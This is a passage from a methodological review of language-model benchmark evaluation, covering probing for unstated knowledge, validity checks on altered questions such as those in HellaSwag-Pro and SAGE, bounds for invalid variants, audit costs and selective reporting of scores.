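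### Knowledge that a model does not state

Other researchers have found correct answers inside models that state wrong ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge of a fact by comparing possible answers in pairs:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one ÷ all such pairs

One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The name is confusing because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The two right answers and four wrong ones form eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma 2 9B gave to each put three pairs in the correct order, compared with five for P(True) and all eight for a probe.

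Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it was missing. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best measure that used only the model's outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

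Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, partly because the sample often didn't contain the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues also used one wording per question, although their definition of knowledge covers all paraphrases. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Haller and colleagues, because a model may contain more knowledge than it states when the wording is familiar and lose that advantage when it isn't.

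Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much of this hidden knowledge is already visible in the output probabilities. They asked Qwen3 models whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, so the smallest model scored exactly 50% by answering "yes" every time. The table compares its results with those of two larger models. The margin is the difference between the scores a model gives to "yes" and "no" before it answers.

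| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the yes–no margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy after adjusting the threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The smallest model favoured "yes" for every conclusion, but more strongly when the conclusion was valid. Requiring a larger margin before counting an answer as "yes" raised its accuracy to 81.0%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect (81.4%), mainly by removing the bias towards "yes". The gains from worked examples on HellaSwag-Pro might also come partly from correcting a bias towards certain answers. The 8B model had a different problem, since 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no".

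This explanation doesn't account for the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because they ranked answers to the same question, and moving a threshold doesn't change a ranking. Another result from Villuri and colleagues is more of a challenge. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness about as well as probes did, or better. But those models often failed by writing fragments, which is less likely when the answer is a name.

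Villuri and colleagues also repeated their probe test without the premises, much as other researchers have removed the contexts from HellaSwag. The AUC fell from 0.962 but was still 0.817, so the probe could often tell valid from invalid conclusions by their plausibility alone. A high AUC is weak evidence of knowledge unless researchers check what other information the probe could be using.

### Testing recall without opening the model

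Outside researchers cannot examine the internals of closed models such as GPT-5, so Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) looked for unstated knowledge through behaviour alone. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models. A model counted as having encoded a fact if it could supply the missing detail after reading the passage that leads up to it, or answer a question placed after that passage. To count as knowing the fact, it had to answer four questions without the passage, two in the original direction and two reversed, with the questions in each pair worded differently.

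GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written or internal reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that a model could not recall without it. For these facts at least, most of the strongest models' failures were failures to recall information they had encoded.

The two standards somewhat exaggerate the gap because encoding required success on only one of two tasks, while knowledge required success on all four questions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each item, it would meet the encoding standard 99% of the time and the knowledge standard only 66%.

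Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed questions were harder when models had to write the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. Failed recall is therefore a less likely explanation for errors on HellaSwag-Pro's reversed questions, which list the options. Those questions also ask what probably happened before, which takes inference as well as memory.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a more direct test, which gives the model only the first token of the right answer and has it complete the rest. Comparing the results with those for equally likely first tokens of wrong answers helps to separate recall from the general benefit of a hint.

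### Probing a negated question

A probe could help explain the failures on negated questions if its training set mixed ordinary and negated statements. A model that ignored "not" would represent "people lift barbells" and "people do not lift barbells" in nearly the same way, and no probe could label both correctly. If the model represented the negation separately from the fact, a linear probe would still fail, because a weighted sum can't reverse one signal depending on another. Success on new statements would suggest that the model itself had combined the negation with the fact.

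Even then, the model might not use that information to answer. To test this, researchers would have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the answer changes as expected. Villuri and colleagues did not run this test, and they describe their probe results as correlational. A failed probe would be harder to interpret, because the information could be absent or stored in a form the probe can't detect.

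## Surveys of benchmark practice and how to combine scores with checks

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that few of the benchmark papers contain enough evidence to distinguish missing knowledge from inconsistent use of knowledge or from faulty questions.

The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini removed papers that did not seem to introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these papers, accepted 445, and answered a fixed list of questions about each benchmark's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

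| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| At least some questions from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Comparison with other benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Bean and colleagues report that 47.8% of the definitions concern phenomena on which researchers disagree, although the counts in their codebook give 53%. They also found that 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on questions that were easy to obtain, and that another 27.0% relied partly on such questions.

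The percentages are approximate because most papers had only one main reviewer. When two experts independently coded 46 of the papers, their average agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.524. For a yes-or-no question, this means they gave the same answer about 76% of the time. The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it includes neither HellaSwag-Pro nor SAGE.

According to the codebook, about 80% of the benchmarks already report scores for subsets of their questions. Only 16% report uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so at least 64% report sub-scores without either. Such a breakdown by question type can make chance differences look like strengths and weaknesses.

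### Recommendations for altered questions

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, several of which apply to robustness benchmarks. They recommend that researchers who reuse a dataset analyse its weaknesses, compare results on the old and new versions, and explain how each change improves validity. HellaSwag-Pro and SAGE include this comparison. An analysis of HellaSwag's weaknesses would also have to cover how often models can answer its questions without the context.

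They also recommend checking the quality of every question, especially in large or automatically generated sets. Researchers can separately measure the other abilities a question requires and adjust scores for them, so that a model doesn't lose points for reasoning because it lacks a fact.

Finally, researchers should sort a model's errors by kind and check whether they correlate with an ability that the benchmark is not meant to measure. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) adds that they should report how often each kind occurs. On HellaSwag-Pro, such an analysis could separate models that overlook a "not" from models that notice it but choose the wrong unlikely ending.

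### Official guidance and margins of error

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft from NIST, the US standards agency, sets out voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, builds on this draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to measure the components of a construct separately, inspect questions by hand where possible, and compare automated scoring with human judgement on a representative sample. But the document leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, so it doesn't explain what to conclude when a check conflicts with a low score.

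NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider range of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because it allows for the choice of questions. A claim about commonsense knowledge needs generalized accuracy because it covers more than the particular scenes in HellaSwag.

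Keller and colleagues used mixed models, which estimate a difficulty for each question, to analyse the results of 22 language models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the language models. This is another reason to doubt that a human baseline can show whether variants are harder for language models.

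Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, examine how the wording of the original questions affects a score. They write the result on question i as:

score = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here θ is the model's accuracy averaged over natural wordings of the question, s is the effect of the particular wording x, and ε is random error. With one wording per question, researchers can't separate θ from s. Jo and Wilson therefore compared the original wordings with many rewordings, using seven small open models and eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, the original wording gave a systematically different result from the rewordings, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. An unusually favourable original wording would raise OA and therefore RLA, even if nothing were wrong with the variants.

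Averaging over rewordings solves this problem only if the effects of the wordings cancel out. That is plausible for ordinary paraphrases but not for HellaSwag-Pro's seven variant types, because a rule such as negation changes the task in the same direction every time. ARA is therefore an average over seven tasks, not an estimate of θ. Jo and Wilson caution that their methods improve reliability but do not resolve construct validity.

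Like Długosz and colleagues, they keep all versions of a question together when calculating margins of error. SAGE's published margins appear to ignore this grouping. The margin for the ARA of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, is 0.71 points, which is what the usual formula gives for 16,800 unrelated questions. If the model always got all seven variants of an original right or all seven wrong, the margin would be √7 times as large, or 1.9 points.

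### SAGE's own caveat

In an appendix to *SAGE*, Li and colleagues describe the benchmark as a diagnostic tool for measuring consistency under controlled variants, "not as a definitive measure of whether a model possesses the underlying knowledge". They explain that a variant can change a question's difficulty in ways that pairing it with its original doesn't fully capture, and that some variants may contain artifacts that affect a model's answer independently of the intended change. They therefore advise reading the three scores (ARA, RLA and CRA) alongside the results for each variant type and a human review of the variants' quality.

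This caveat is hard to reconcile with their introduction, which presents failures on negated questions as a weakness in knowledge, but it fits the evidence better. Li and colleagues found that each type of variant accounted for a very similar share of the total drop across models of the same family, and they suggest that the difficulty comes from how a question is altered. A weakness common to all the models would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from this result whether the questions or the models are responsible.

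Their chart of these shares also can't replace the accuracy on each type. A model that lost 5 points overall and one that lost 35 would look the same on the chart if negation accounted for 40% of each loss.

SAGE's results on MMLU, the collection of exam-style questions, show how misleading a single aggregate can be:

| Model | OA | ARA | CRA | CRA ÷ OA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.12% | 67.33% | 64.76% | 68.8% |
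| Qwen3.5-2B | 46.22% | 45.86% | 24.37% | 52.7% |

By RLA, Qwen3.5-2B is the most robust of the 12 models, with a drop of only 0.36 points, and GPT-4o is the least robust. But Qwen answered both the original and the variant correctly in only 24% of pairs, slightly more than the 21% or so expected if its results on the two were unrelated. When GPT-4o answered an original correctly, it was more likely than Qwen to answer the variant correctly too.

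### A procedure for combining scores and checks

Li and colleagues do not explain how to combine scores with the analyses and checks they recommend. The following procedure is an original synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Before testing the model, write down the claim, the variant types that bear on it and the main scores.
2. Draw a random sample of each variant type. Have people answer the questions without seeing the official answers, and then judge whether each variant follows its rule, has the right label and has only one right answer. Record the three judgements separately, because a wrong label distorts the score while a broken rule may distort only the breakdown.
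3. Use the same scoring method for every model. Report OA, accuracy on each variant type, and how often the model got both questions, only the original, only the variant or neither right. Calculate margins of error that keep all variants of an original together.
4. Estimate accuracy on the valid variants alone. If the drop could then be zero, do not claim that the model is less accurate on variants.
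5. For each type on which a drop remains, test the other explanations. Options-only tests can reveal shortcuts, separate tests can measure added skills such as handling negation, and direct questions can show whether the model knows the fact. A comparison with unaltered questions of similar difficulty can show how much of the drop comes from harder questions.
6. Report ARA, RLA and CRA as summaries of these results, and limit the conclusion to what the checks support.

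The order matters because a later check can mislead if an earlier one has failed. For example, if many negated questions have wrong labels, a separate test showing that the model handles negation well would not explain why the model failed those questions.

### Correcting for invalid variants

In the manual check of 350 SAGE variants, 13.4% were invalid. ARA combines the model's results on valid and invalid variants:

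ARA = (1 − e) × V + e × I

Here e is the share of variants that are invalid, V is accuracy on the valid ones, and I is the share of invalid ones on which the model received a point. Solving for V gives:

V = (ARA − e × I) ÷ (1 − e)

Li and colleagues do not report I, but it must lie between 0 and 100%. V is lowest if the model received a point for every invalid variant and highest if it received none. For GPT-4o on HellaSwag, the two limits are:

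- Lowest: (65.68 − 13.4) ÷ 0.866 = 60.4%
- Highest: 65.68 ÷ 0.866 = 75.8%

The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski derived limits of this kind in 1995 for data that contain a limited share of errors, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-70B gives a very different result:

| Model | OA | ARA | Possible accuracy on valid variants |
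|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.17% | 65.68% | 60.4% to 75.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.54% | 35.68% | 25.7% to 41.2% |

GPT-4o's upper limit is above its OA, so invalid variants could explain its whole drop. Llama-3.1-70B would still drop by about 30 points. That drop would disappear only if half of all the variants were invalid and the model had received no points for them.

GPT-4o's case is less clear than it looks in the table because its published figures are inconsistent. Li and colleagues list its RLA as 11.44 points, but its OA minus its ARA is 8.49. If the RLA is right and one of the other two figures is wrong, a drop of between one and two points would remain even at the upper limit.

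The limits are also worst cases. GPT-4o's drop vanishes only if it received a point for fewer than about 11% of the invalid variants. This is unlikely if many of them merely broke the rule for their type, since a model can still answer such questions correctly. If GPT-4o received a point for 25% of them, its accuracy on valid variants would be 72.0%, about two points below its OA. If it did equally well on valid and invalid variants, the correction would not change its accuracy. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case limits on surveys with missing answers in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often too conservative.

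The share of invalid variants is uncertain, but plausibly between 10% and 17%. At 10%, GPT-4o's upper limit would be 73.0%, just below its OA, and at 17% it would be 79.1%.

Even after a perfect correction for invalid variants, the remaining variants could be harder than their originals, and some of the originals are faulty too. A fair comparison would apply the same checks to originals and variants and use only the originals whose variants remain.

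### Narrowing the range

Knowing the share of invalid variants of each type can narrow the limits on a model's accuracy because it rules out some of the extreme cases. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 restatements, all valid, and 1,000 scenario refinements, of which 300 are invalid. A model is marked correct on 900 restatements and 200 refinements, so its ARA is 55%. If we knew only that 15% of all variants were invalid, we would put its accuracy on the valid ones between 47.1% and 64.7%. But the model was marked correct on only 200 refinements, so at most 200 of its correct marks can be for invalid variants, which raises the lower limit to 52.9%. Similarly, the upper limit falls when a model has fewer wrong answers on a type than that type has invalid variants, because some of the invalid variants must then have been marked correct.

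Knowing the error rate for each question type also lets readers draw conclusions about types with few faults, even when other types have many. Models averaged about 9% on HellaSwag-Pro's negated questions. If 2% of those questions were invalid, a model that scored 9% would have an accuracy of between 7.1% and 9.2% on the valid ones, no matter how many of the scenario-refinement questions were faulty.

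The simplest improvement would be to look up the model's answers to the 350 variants that people have already checked. Its accuracy on the 303 valid ones would estimate V without any assumption about the invalid ones. For GPT-4o, the margin of error would be about 5 points in either direction, compared with a worst-case range of more than 15 points.

Prediction-powered inference can make more use of such a sample. It applies an automatic judge to every item and corrects the result by the judge's average error on the items people have checked. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a software package that includes such corrections, and notes that the method works poorly with very few human labels. Applying the method to SAGE would also require a new judge, because SAGE's verifier accepted every variant in the benchmark and so can't distinguish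 between them.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that language models may make the same errors because they share training data and methods. When several models judge a variant, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges, and researchers still need human judgements to find out how accurate the models are.

### The cost of checking

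Reviewing about 180 variants of each type, or roughly 1,250 for all seven types, would be enough to estimate a validity rate near 87% to within 5 points. If the $7,064 spent on annotating HellaSwag-Pro had gone entirely on reviewing its 24,260 candidates, each review would have cost about 29 cents. At that rate, 1,250 reviews would cost about $365, which is more than the $284 spent on all the SAGE experiments but about 5% of the HellaSwag-Pro annotation cost. Questions about medicine or law would cost more to review because they need experts.

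Checking benchmark items can change results enough to justify the effort. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports errors in about 42% of the sampled items from two datasets for translating English into formal logic. Correcting them raised the measured accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 points.

Researchers can save money by sending suspicious questions to human reviewers first. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the pattern of models' right and wrong answers to flag questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's o1 reviewed 100 GSM8K questions, and 98% of those it flagged as invalid were invalid.

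Such methods can still miss many faults. Song and Park compared their warning signals with expert reviews of 373 MMLU questions. The signals caught only two to four of the nine questions the experts had found faulty, so Song and Park recommend using them to choose which questions people review first.

A targeted search also can't show how common faults are. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrected a benchmark by examining questions that one system answered confidently but got wrong according to the answer key. The benchmark's overall error rate remains unknown because nobody has audited a random sample. Reviewing only failed questions can also bias scores upwards, because it restores points that a model unfairly lost without removing points that it unfairly gained.

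The two approaches work best together, with a targeted search to find and repair bad variants and a random sample to estimate how many remain. The sample should cover each type of variant separately, because error rates can vary widely within a collection. The audit in *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, removed 5.3% of 69,168 benchmark questions, but the share ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% across benchmarks.

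### The risk of selective reporting

Reporting many sub-scores gives developers more opportunities to advertise the best ones. It can also produce false findings by chance. If a model were equally accurate on originals and on all seven variant types, seven independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would give at least one significant difference 30% of the time.

Selective reporting already happens with single scores. *GardenBench* (2026) describes how developers can publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and omit weaker results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, where some companies could test several versions of a model privately and submit only the best. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. Withholding sub-scores would not prevent selective reporting, and it would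 hide weaknesses such as a very low score on negation.

A better safeguard is to report every variant type in a fixed order, including types that did badly in the manual check. Evaluators can also name a few main tests in advance, correct those for the number of comparisons and label the rest exploratory. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) separates its tests in this way, although it also leaves some secondary results uncorrected. The evalstats package widens the margins of error when a user compares several models or prompts at once.

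Publicly registering an analysis plan offers less protection here than in a medical trial, because researchers can try the analysis on an existing language model before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) therefore proposes committing to an analysis before the model to be tested is available.

Evaluators should also limit how finely they divide the scores. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, argue that a sub-score is not worth reporting if it is too unreliable or adds nothing to the total. Accuracy on negated questions clearly adds something to ARA, and HellaSwag-Pro has 1,600 of them. But if evaluators also divided the results by topic and language, leaving only 50 questions in each group, the margin of error could reach 14 points.

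### Checks for each claim

The evidence an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Comparing two models on the same variants requires much less evidence than claiming that either lacks knowledge.

| Claim | Scores to report | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is more accurate than model B on these variants | ARA and accuracy by type | Same scoring method; margins of error that group variants by original; labels that do not favour either model |
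| The model is less accurate on variants than on originals | OA, ARA and RLA | Manual checks of both sets; correction for invalid variants |
| The model is less robust than people | OA and ARA for both | Enough people and questions; the same instructions and answer options |
| Rewording changes the model's answers | Restatement accuracy; gains and losses for each question | Human check that the meaning is the same; repeated runs of each wording |
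| The model has trouble with negation | Accuracy on negated questions | Valid labels for that type; negated questions about facts the model knows; options-only test |
| The model uses its knowledge inconsistently | CRA and all four outcomes for each pair | Direct questions about the facts; repeated runs; controls for difficulty and added skills |
| The model lacks the knowledge | Accuracy by fact across several forms | Direct questions in several wordings; a test of whether stating the fact helps; probes where the model is open |
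| The model memorised the originals | OA and RLA on old and new questions | New originals of similar difficulty, altered by the same rules |
| The model will be unreliable in ordinary use | Accuracy by type and results on realistic tasks | Evidence that failures on the benchmark predict failures on those tasks |
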